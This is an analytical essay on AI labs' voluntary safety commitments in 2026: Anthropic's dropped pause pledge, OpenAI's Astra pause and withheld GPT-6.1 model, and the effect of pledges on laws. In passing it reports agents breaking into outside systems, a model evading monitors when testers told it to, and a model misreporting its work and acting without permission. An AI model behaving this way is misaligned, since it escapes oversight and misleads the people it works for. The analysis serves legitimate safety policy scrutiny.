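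The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published the main outside review of these changes, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

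Anthropic still came first, with a C+ overall and a B− for its safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C overall. The panel evidently considered all the frameworks weak, though some more than others.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. These are good reasons to treat the letter grades cautiously, since another panel might have marked differently. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents.

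Williams and Freund share some of the critics' worries. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the release will no longer look like a broken promise. A pause would also have been a believable warning to governments because of what Anthropic would have given up by pausing. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will get much less attention.

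Some critics were less alarmed than others because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the old promise had little effect, so deleting it changed little. Suppose that, in situations where the promise required a pause, Anthropic would have paused 15% of the time with the promise and 10% of the time without it. Deleting the promise would then reduce the chance of a pause by five percentage points, even though it was a major change to the text.

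#### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky pressed for the new version of Anthropic's policy for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next important thresholds within two years, and the old version's higher levels implied protecting model weights from hackers working for governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting it heavily enough to have a similar effect.

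According to Karnofsky, the prospect of an impossible requirement had already damaged Anthropic's work. ASL-3 had given staff an urgent, achievable target. For ASL-4, they seemed to have to choose between long shots that would probably waste effort and ordinary improvements that would not meet the standard.

Karnofsky also says the commitment distorted how Anthropic judged risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a pause and greatly harmed the company, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but someone under that pressure might not be able to tell.

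Karnofsky also does not think a pause would have been an effective warning. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high, but it could not show that the risk was low either. He expects a company to spend a long time in this position. If it paused, rivals would use the pause to catch up, and the public might conclude that it had raised a false alarm.

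A hypothetical example shows how a strict promise could have less effect than a flexible one. In both cases, a model has actually crossed the threshold.

| | Strict promise | Flexible promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company admits it | 30% | 90% |
| How much the promise then raises the chance of strong safeguards | 60 points | 25 points |
| Effect for each model that crosses | 18 points | 22.5 points |

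A company under the strict promise adds safeguards more reliably once it admits the danger, but it admits the danger so seldom that the flexible promise does slightly more good. If it admitted the danger 50% of the time under the strict promise, the effect would be 30 points and the strict promise would be better. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on how badly a strict promise distorts a company's judgement. He says Anthropic made no unreasonable decisions, which suggests the distortion had not yet gone very far.

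Another way to deal with the distortion is to let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, since they would lose nothing if the company had to pause. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky says the company wants to do such reviews much sooner, but that it has little experience with them and that many potential reviewers have ties to its staff. These difficulties are real, but they are also a reason to invest in independent reviewers, whichever kind of promise a company makes.

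Karnofsky seems right that the old policy would eventually have required something Anthropic was not going to do. That doesn't mean the company had to drop the whole promise. It could have kept a promise to pause for a fixed period, such as sixty days, while it published its evidence and asked governments and rivals to respond. That would have been manageable and easy to check. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments Anthropic could have added, including minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

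#### The AI research threshold

The new policy was soon tested when Anthropic said, in a 10 November 2026 filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Version 3.0 defined that threshold as AI speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed that much acceleration from current ones.

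At this point, Version 3.0 committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, goals the company describes as "no hard commitments". The announcement therefore did not oblige it to stop anything, and it was still testing unreleased models in early December. The old policy used the same measure for its highest AI research threshold. By Karnofsky's account, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to protect model weights from governments or pause. A year earlier, the same announcement would have put Anthropic under the most expensive binding commitment any lab had faced.

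Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer had such drastic consequences. The November statement fits that prediction, because Anthropic said the threshold had been met before it had seen the full effect in its current models.

But Anthropic had other reasons to be candid. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a securities filing. METR had also published an assessment five days earlier, based partly on internal data, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If the new policy had made Anthropic as frank as Karnofsky hoped, an outside evaluator should have found less to correct in that report.

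### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved security. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

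OpenAI provides the best public example so far of an if-then commitment becoming expensive. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind, and restarted it on 28 August. Experts told Fortune (2026) that computing for the break-in investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

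OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Critical threshold as reasons for pausing. The two-week pause followed the break-in, in which Astra was not involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July, but OpenAI did not announce its finding about Astra until August. The framework's Critical rule is therefore unlikely to have caused that pause, unless staff already suspected that Astra was near the threshold.

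The framework is more likely to have caused OpenAI's next measures, because they applied to the model that had triggered its rule and began when the rule took effect. After its finding on 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, not just during training and tests, as before. It also put all Astra work under its strictest security rules, and much of that work stayed on hold until teams could move it to more secure systems.

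Anthropic is a useful comparison because six months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its own 186-page report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September, it had revealed that it too had temporarily stopped some advanced training because of concerns about rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

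Anthropic had not promised to pause, but it did when the industry's agents started breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI would therefore probably have stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident even if it had never published a framework. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, and its pause may have been much smaller.

Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. OpenAI did slow down and cited its policy, but it released Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. Karnofsky could fairly say that he would expect a company to tolerate a delay of a few weeks. No lab has yet kept a promise that delayed it by several months.

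OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and made no attempt to attack surrounding systems in simulations based on the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. An independent reviewer might have accepted these results or asked for another month of work, but the framework gave no one outside OpenAI the power to ask for more work.

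### The model OpenAI held back in September

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

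Beaumont described the decision as a delay, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company was giving up on the release, planned for October, and would concentrate on making later models safer. If Zeff is right, OpenAI lost the whole benefit of a finished model, a much bigger sacrifice than a few weeks' wait.

#### The case for the framework

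These are the kinds of problems OpenAI's framework was supposed to prevent. *Path to Astra*, written four weeks earlier, said that a model at the Critical level needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. A more capable successor to Astra would probably also have been Critical, and one that exceeded its instructions more often than Astra did would be hard to release under that rule. OpenAI had set the rule before it faced this decision, so it did not invent the rule to justify the decision.

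But Jain refers to a bar in the published explanation without saying where it came from. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the reported failures were in honesty and obedience. OpenAI's release rules might have included a pass mark for those tests, or its researchers might have judged the results unacceptable after seeing them.

#### The case for public pressure

OpenAI was also having a difficult September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, employees had resigned, former researchers had published warnings, and Altman had talked to staff about a joint pause with other labs. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three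 months. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the labs to slow down.

OpenAI announced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra the evening before its president went to the White House to sign the accord on AI safety. The next day, Altman told a television interviewer that the company had to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety", Rugaber and colleagues reported. Altman was referring directly to public opinion, but a company following its framework would also want to reassure people.

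President Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI could have released the model without angering the White House. A wish to please the president is therefore a poor explanation for holding it back. Worry about Congress, customers and its own researchers is a better one.

#### A cheaper sacrifice than it looked

Holding the model back may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have at another time. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a very strong product, less than four weeks earlier. Demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had run short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A second launch in October could have made the shortage worse.

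Customers would also have disliked some of the model's faults. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts doesn't want one that lies about what it did or acts without permission. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to fix these faults even without a framework.

On this evidence, public pressure and ordinary product concerns could have produced the decision without the framework. The framework probably contributed by ensuring that someone ran the tests and by giving researchers a recognised way to object. An evaluator could reach a firmer conclusion with the test results, any pass mark OpenAI had set before seeing them, and the record of who proposed holding the model back. If the model had failed a mark set in August, the framework would explain much of the decision. If it had passed every formal requirement and managers stopped it anyway after the news of 25 September, pressure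 would be the better explanation.

### How to tell a correction from a retreat

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a promise, so an evaluator should not count every change as a failure. Karnofsky complains that people treat revising a promise as dishonourable in itself. He is right that a company that can never correct a mistake will be reluctant to promise anything. But a company that is backing out of a promise will also describe the change as a correction.

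Timing is the first thing to check. A lab that loosens a rule two years before anyone expects it to apply is probably judging the rule on its merits, while a lab that does so the week before a launch may mainly want the launch to go ahead. The relevant date is when staff first expected the rule to become burdensome, which can be long before a model triggers it. Karnofsky started pressing for version 3.0 in February 2025, so it wasn't a last-minute reaction, but he did so partly because he expected models to reach the higher thresholds soon. He argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal, which is probably true.

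Advance notice matters because outsiders can object to a proposed change more easily than to a finished one. If a company publishes the old and new wording side by side, with its reasons, a month before the change takes effect, critics have a chance to find problems and staff have a chance to say whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, and Karnofsky showed drafts to people privately, but the public saw the new policy only once it was final.

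Approval by a company's own leaders is weak evidence of whether a change to a commitment was a correction. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Both version 2.2 and version 3.0 were subject to that process, so approval doesn't show which of them was a correction. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. Approval would be stronger evidence if it came from people who lose nothing when a product is late.

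The most informative check is to look at what the company replaced the old promise with. If the old rule was unworkable, a company that still cares about the same danger should be able to offer a workable one. The new rule should require the company to give something up, and outsiders should be able to tell whether the company follows it.

| Change | Timing | Notice | What replaced the old promise |
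|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2, May 2025 | Eight days before the standard first applied | Published with little explanation | A narrower version of the same standard |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Three months before it first treated a model as high-risk for biology | Announced with the new framework | Conditions on using the clause, which OpenAI judges |
| RSP 3.0, February 2026 | Before the higher thresholds, but when leaders thought them possible within two years | Long explanation on publication | Regular risk reports and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

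The timing of RSP 2.2 makes it look like a retreat, although the new standard was probably more realistic. OpenAI's clause is harder to classify because the company has not publicly relied on it. When OpenAI released Astra, it said the safeguards met its framework and did not justify the release by pointing to what rivals had done.

The risk reports in RSP 3.0 correct a real weakness in the old policy, which contained much less about the overall danger from a company's models, including ones it uses only internally. But dropping the promise to pause was a retreat, even if it was a wise one, because nothing in the new policy would require Anthropic to make a similar sacrifice for safety.

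An evaluator can also look at several revisions together. If companies were only learning from experience, they would sometimes find a promise too weak and make it more demanding. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four large developers had all loosened their pause pledges, while several of the four had published fuller frameworks. Companies seem to be adding promises about documentation and removing promises to pause, which is what we would expect if the burden of keeping promises were driving the revisions.

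OpenAI's next revision offers a chance to test this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework just as its models were reaching the highest thresholds. The timing is suspicious, but the safeguards OpenAI announced with the rewrite were stricter than before. Evaluators can check whether the new text would have required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, OpenAI will have turned a decision it made under pressure into a rule that applies even without that pressure.

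## Effects on rivals and on the law

A pledge can affect others even if it doesn't change the company that made it. Suppose a lab that already has outsiders test every model pledges to keep doing so. A rival that has never used outside testers worries about looking careless and hires some. A senator who was about to support a bill requiring outside tests decides the pledge is enough. An evaluator who examined only the first lab would correctly find no change, but would miss the rival's new testing, which made AI safer, and the loss of the senator's support for the bill, which may have made AI more dangerous.

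### Imitation between labs

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months and informed later laws. The first claim is easier to check against dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its general description of such policies |
| Late October 2023 | OpenAI says it is writing a policy of this kind |
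| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and companies sign the Seoul commitments |

The order of events fits Anthropic's claim, but it would also fit if both companies had been responding to METR or to the British government. OpenAI could have got the idea from METR, which was already pitching it to developers and published its own description a week after the RSP. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, including how they would handle "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI would have needed something to say under that heading even if Anthropic had published nothing.

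Google DeepMind wrote that its framework drew on the broader conversation about responsible capability scaling. That conversation included METR's work and the summit as well as Anthropic's policy. The frameworks also differ in structure, which suggests each lab drafted its own. One critic of Anthropic's governance, who thought its rivals were worse, complained that OpenAI's security requirements seemed inadequate and that Google DeepMind had not committed to specific security measures for specific capabilities. If the idea did spread from Anthropic, its rivals adopted a somewhat weaker version.

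The RSP probably brought the other two frameworks forward by some months, because a working example is easier to adapt than an outline and a lab without a policy looked worse once a rival had one. Even without it, both companies would probably have had a framework by the end of the Seoul summit. Internal OpenAI drafts would help settle this. If OpenAI's staff had a version with thresholds and safeguards before 19 September 2023, Anthropic deserves little credit for the idea.

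Labs can copy each other's exceptions as well as their commitments. The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones, and OpenAI's 2025 framework contained a similar clause. The resemblance doesn't prove copying, since both companies faced the same competitors. But an evaluator who credits Anthropic with spreading this kind of policy should ask whether it also spread the exception.

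Rivals can also gain from another lab's pledge without changing their own practices. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes an earlier warning that patchy enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage in a global race. If a careful lab delays a model by two months and its customers move to a lab with weaker safeguards, part of the delay's safety benefit is lost.

### From company policies to laws

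Anthropic's second claim has better support, though mainly for the form of the laws. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had already defended an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, by saying that it asked large labs to do what they had committed to doing. The pledges gave him an answer to companies that called that bill unworkable. But politicians use whatever arguments are available, and Wiener might have persisted without the pledges.

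The argument did not stop Governor Gavin Newsom from vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report when he rewrote SB 53. The veto and the report, as well as the companies' frameworks, therefore shaped the final law.

Company safety frameworks cannot have prompted the European Parliament to support duties on the makers of general-purpose models, because it voted for those duties in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published the first one. The frameworks could still have influenced the 2025 Code of Practice, under which companies write a safety framework similar to those many of them had already promised at the Seoul summit.

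A law modelled on existing practice may require only what companies already do. California's SB 53, for instance, lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. To judge whether the pledges helped, an evaluator has to guess what legislators would have written without them. They might have passed nothing, because they had no example to work from, or they might have followed the rules for aviation or medicines, where a regulator decides whether a product is safe enough to sell. SB 53 lacks the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required, but the veto of SB 1047 explains this better than the frameworks do.

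### How a pledge can head off a law

Companies have long used voluntary action to avoid regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this for polluting industries as a game in three stages:

1. The companies choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily.
2. The public sees the cuts and decides whether to campaign for a law. A campaign costs money and effort, first to get organised and then to lobby. If the public campaigns, the companies lobby against it, and the strength of the law depends on both efforts.
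3. The companies make and sell their products, paying for whatever cuts they have promised or the law requires.

The companies reason backwards from the last stage. They work out what a law would cost them, then offer the smallest cut that would persuade the public not to campaign. That cut satisfies:

value of the voluntary cut = value of the total cut after a campaign − cost of the campaign

Here is an invented example, with everything measured by its value to the public:

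| Voluntary cut | Total cut after a campaign | Cost of the campaign | Public's gain if it campaigns | Public's gain if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 | 110 | 35 | 75 | 60 |
| 80 | 112 | 32 | 80 | 80 |

The public would gain 60 by fighting an industry that had done nothing. An offer of 60 still doesn't prevent a campaign, because the public can keep the 60 and campaign for more. At 80, a campaign is no longer worth the effort, so the companies offer 80 and no law passes, provided the offer costs them less than the law and the lobbying would have.

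In this example, pollution falls by less than it would have under the law (80 instead of 100), but the public is better off (80 instead of 60) because it avoids the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues proved that both sides gain whenever companies pre-empt a law in this way, as long as one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works.

The size of the voluntary cut depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If organising is so hard that nobody would campaign, the companies offer nothing. As it gets easier, they have to offer more, and if it gets very easy, they may fight the law instead of trying to pre-empt it. Pre-emption is also harder when each company acts alone, because each would rather let the others pay for the cuts, and a joint pledge helps with this.

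Maxwell and colleagues supported the model with data on 17 toxic chemicals. Between 1987 and 1992, American states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups released less of these chemicals per dollar of industrial output. The researchers tried to account for clean states attracting environmentalists, but states with more conservation group members could still differ in other ways. If they are right that the threat of a law drives voluntary action, then without its pre-emptive pledge a company would have faced a fight over legislation, which it might have lost.

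The model's reassuring result about welfare assumes that companies can't undo their voluntary cuts, perhaps because they have built cleaner factories, but an AI company can rewrite its pledge. Suppose the public accepts the offer of 80, the campaign breaks up, and two years later the companies let their efforts slip to 50. The public would then be worse off than if it had fought for the law and got 60, and it would have to start organising again.

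A pledge can also delay a law that eventually passes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of activists, companies and regulators, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a year or two matters more for AI than for most industries, since labs may release several generations of models in that time.

### Voluntary commitments in a race

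The best-known theoretical case for voluntary AI commitments also depends on their being hard to break. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing to build a powerful AI system. It builds on an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (2019). A careful team pays for safety work and moves at speed 1. A careless team skips this work and moves at a faster speed, *s*. The first to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. But a careless winner has a probability *p* of causing a disaster and losing everything.

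The prize is so large that running costs hardly matter. Two careless teams finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones but keep the prize only if they avoid disaster, so carelessness is better for the pair when:

*s* × (1 − *p*) > 1

What each team will do is a different matter. A careless team wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one. A careful team wins half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, carelessness pays when:

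1.5 × *s* × (1 − *p*) > 0.5

In their main example a careless team is 1.5 times as fast, which gives three zones:

| Chance of disaster | Better for the two teams together | What teams do without commitments or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Taking the risk | Take the risk |
| 33% to 78% | Being careful | Take the risk |
| Above 78% | Being careful | Are careful |

Only the middle zone needs a remedy. Punishing every careless team would help there, but in the first zone it would discourage risks that are worth taking under the model's assumptions. A regulator may not know which zone the industry is in.

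Han and colleagues therefore let teams promise each other, before the race starts, that they will be careful. The agreement holds only if both teams join. A team that refuses can take risks without punishment, but if a team joins and then breaks its promise, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who tend to copy successful strategies.

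When the risk was low, most players refused to commit and took the risk. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful players committed, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher levels of risk, players were mostly careful without any agreement. Compared with punishing all risk-taking, commitments prevented more carelessness in the middle zone and interfered less in the low-risk zone. When punishers lost as much as the cheats they punished, some players promised to be careful and then cheated.

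The successful players in the middle zone were careful only with a rival that had also committed. They cut corners too when a rival refused, so refusing brought no advantage. OpenAI's clause on rivals is a little like this, but OpenAI has no way to slow down a competitor that breaks a promise. The 2023 and Seoul commitments had no such penalty either. California's fines for violating a published framework come closer to the penalty Han and colleagues studied, so their results support combining voluntary promises with legal enforcement much more than they support promises alone.

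The model also counts only the teams' own gains and losses. A careless winner loses its prize in a disaster, but nobody outside the race is hurt. If a disaster could kill members of the public, taking the risk might be bad for society even when *p* is well below 33%. Because the model has no legislators, it can't show whether a promise makes a law less likely.

### Do pledges make people want less regulation?

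Voluntary commitments can pre-empt a law only if the people who might demand one are satisfied with less. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

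*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) found little evidence that companies' voluntary efforts reduce public support for regulation, in two experiments with over 2,800 Americans that used real company campaigns. Learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Learning about Walmart's efforts to protect bees raised support for restricting insecticides by about 3 points out of 100. People thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the restrictions, which was associated with more support, but also that the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less.

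Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide action and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points. This is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary voters. It is weaker evidence about activists and officials, whom Kim and colleagues did not test. That gap matters because a few officials can decide whether a bill gets a vote.

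Survey results on AI are also mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) linked trust in AI companies to weaker support for strict regulation, but the link was no longer significant after accounting for how dangerous people thought AI was. A pledge might therefore reduce support for regulation mainly by making AI seem safer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, and people on average preferred government authority to private authority. Neither survey measured how the same people's views changed after a pledge.

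Activists may respond differently, because they must choose which proposal to spend time on. *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy, whereas good RSPs were a concrete first step that needed public support. If that persuaded some campaigners to switch, RSPs may have weakened demand for a legally required pause, even though they were not proposed as a substitute for law.

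### The Senate bill of 29 September 2026

On the day that six companies signed the White House accord, one senator's objection kept the Senate from taking up a bill for mandatory safety reviews. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

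The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. In Roll Call's account, he didn't cite the accord as a reason.

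The order of events also counts against the accord as the cause. Cruz objected before the White House released the text, and the prospects for legislation had been poor for weeks:

- By 11 September, senators negotiating a separate bipartisan bill disagreed over how far it should go, as Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported.
- On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the chance to act before the November elections "essentially shut".
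- By 17 September, an objection had stopped another AI safety bill, this one from a Republican, John Kennedy, who had also asked for unanimous consent. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) describes the episode.
- Early on 29 September, hours before the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the bipartisan talks were at a standstill.

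Warner's request would therefore almost certainly have failed without the accord. Senators may have known that an accord was coming, but the Kennedy bill shows that they could block such a request without one. The accord and the objection to Warner's bill may also both stem from the preference for light regulation that Cruz and the Trump administration had held for two years.

The accord could still make a later law less likely. When asked about legislation that day, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to writing any and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". This is weak evidence that the accord made a law less likely, because Johnson might have found another reason to wait. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's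 chief executive called it only "a start".

There is also evidence on the other side. The accord's text acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two weeks earlier, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had been pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On the day of the signing, Hawley used a newspaper article to call for mandatory testing.

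Cruz said that his committee could take up the bipartisan bill only after the elections, so the weeks after them are a better test than 29 September. If senators who had supported mandatory testing in early September began to cite the accord as a reason to wait, that would be evidence of pre-emption. A new draft that made the accord's controls compulsory would be evidence against it.

### Counting the chance of a displaced law

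Even a small change in the chance of a law can reverse the conclusion about whether a pledge helps. Suppose that over the next few years, independent experts would test 40% of the most powerful models with neither a pledge nor a law, 50% with only a pledge, and 90% with a law, whether or not there was also a pledge. A company-level test of the pledge would measure an effect of 10 percentage points.

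Without the pledge, the law has a 30% chance of passing. Companies would test 90% of models if it passed and 40% if it didn't, so the expected share tested is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40, or 55%. If the pledge raises voluntary testing to 50% but lowers the law's chance of passing to 10%, the expected share is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50, or 54%. The pledge would then lower the expected share of models tested by one percentage point, even though it increased voluntary testing.

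In general:

overall effect = (1 − *q*) × (*v* − *b*) − (*r* − *q*) × (*L* − *b*)

Here *b* is the share tested with neither pledge nor law, *v* is the share with only the pledge, and *L* is the share under the law. The chance of a law is *r* without the pledge and *q* with it. The first part of the formula is the pledge's direct effect, which counts only if no law passes. The second part is the loss from making a law less likely, which becomes a gain if the pledge makes a law more likely.

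The table compares this pledge with one that mostly restates existing practice and raises the share tested only from 40% to 41%:

| Chance of a law with the pledge | Overall effect of the stronger pledge | Overall effect of the restated practice |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +9.0 points | +3.2 points |
| 30% (no change) | +7.0 points | +0.7 points |
| 20% | +3.0 points | −4.2 points |
| 10% | −1.0 points | −9.1 points |

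The stronger pledge does harm only if it cuts the chance of a law by more than 17.5 percentage points. The weaker one does harm if it cuts that chance by more than about 1.4 points, which is far too small to detect. A pledge that restates existing practice can therefore do harm, and its overall effect depends almost entirely on how it affects the law and other companies.

The result also depends on which law the pledge might displace. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft under negotiation in September would have given companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. An evaluator would have to subtract the protection those state laws provided from the federal law's benefits. If a weak federal law replaced California's and New York's rules, a pledge that delayed it could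 have had some unintended benefit.

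## A full judgement: the White House accord of September 2026

None of the accord's deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so an evaluator could still record baselines without knowing how the companies would behave.

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to put four things in place:

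1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
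4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The accord has no penalties. Duball reported that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

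The September text had no dates either. The companies agreed on some when they met the task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX now owns xAI, so it appears in xAI's place in the December statement. The last column gives the least a company could do and still keep its commitment.

| Deadline | Promise | Least a company could do |
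|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give an existing team the job |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for a narrow audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish plans it had already made |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write down what it already does |
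| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Try to arrange a meeting |

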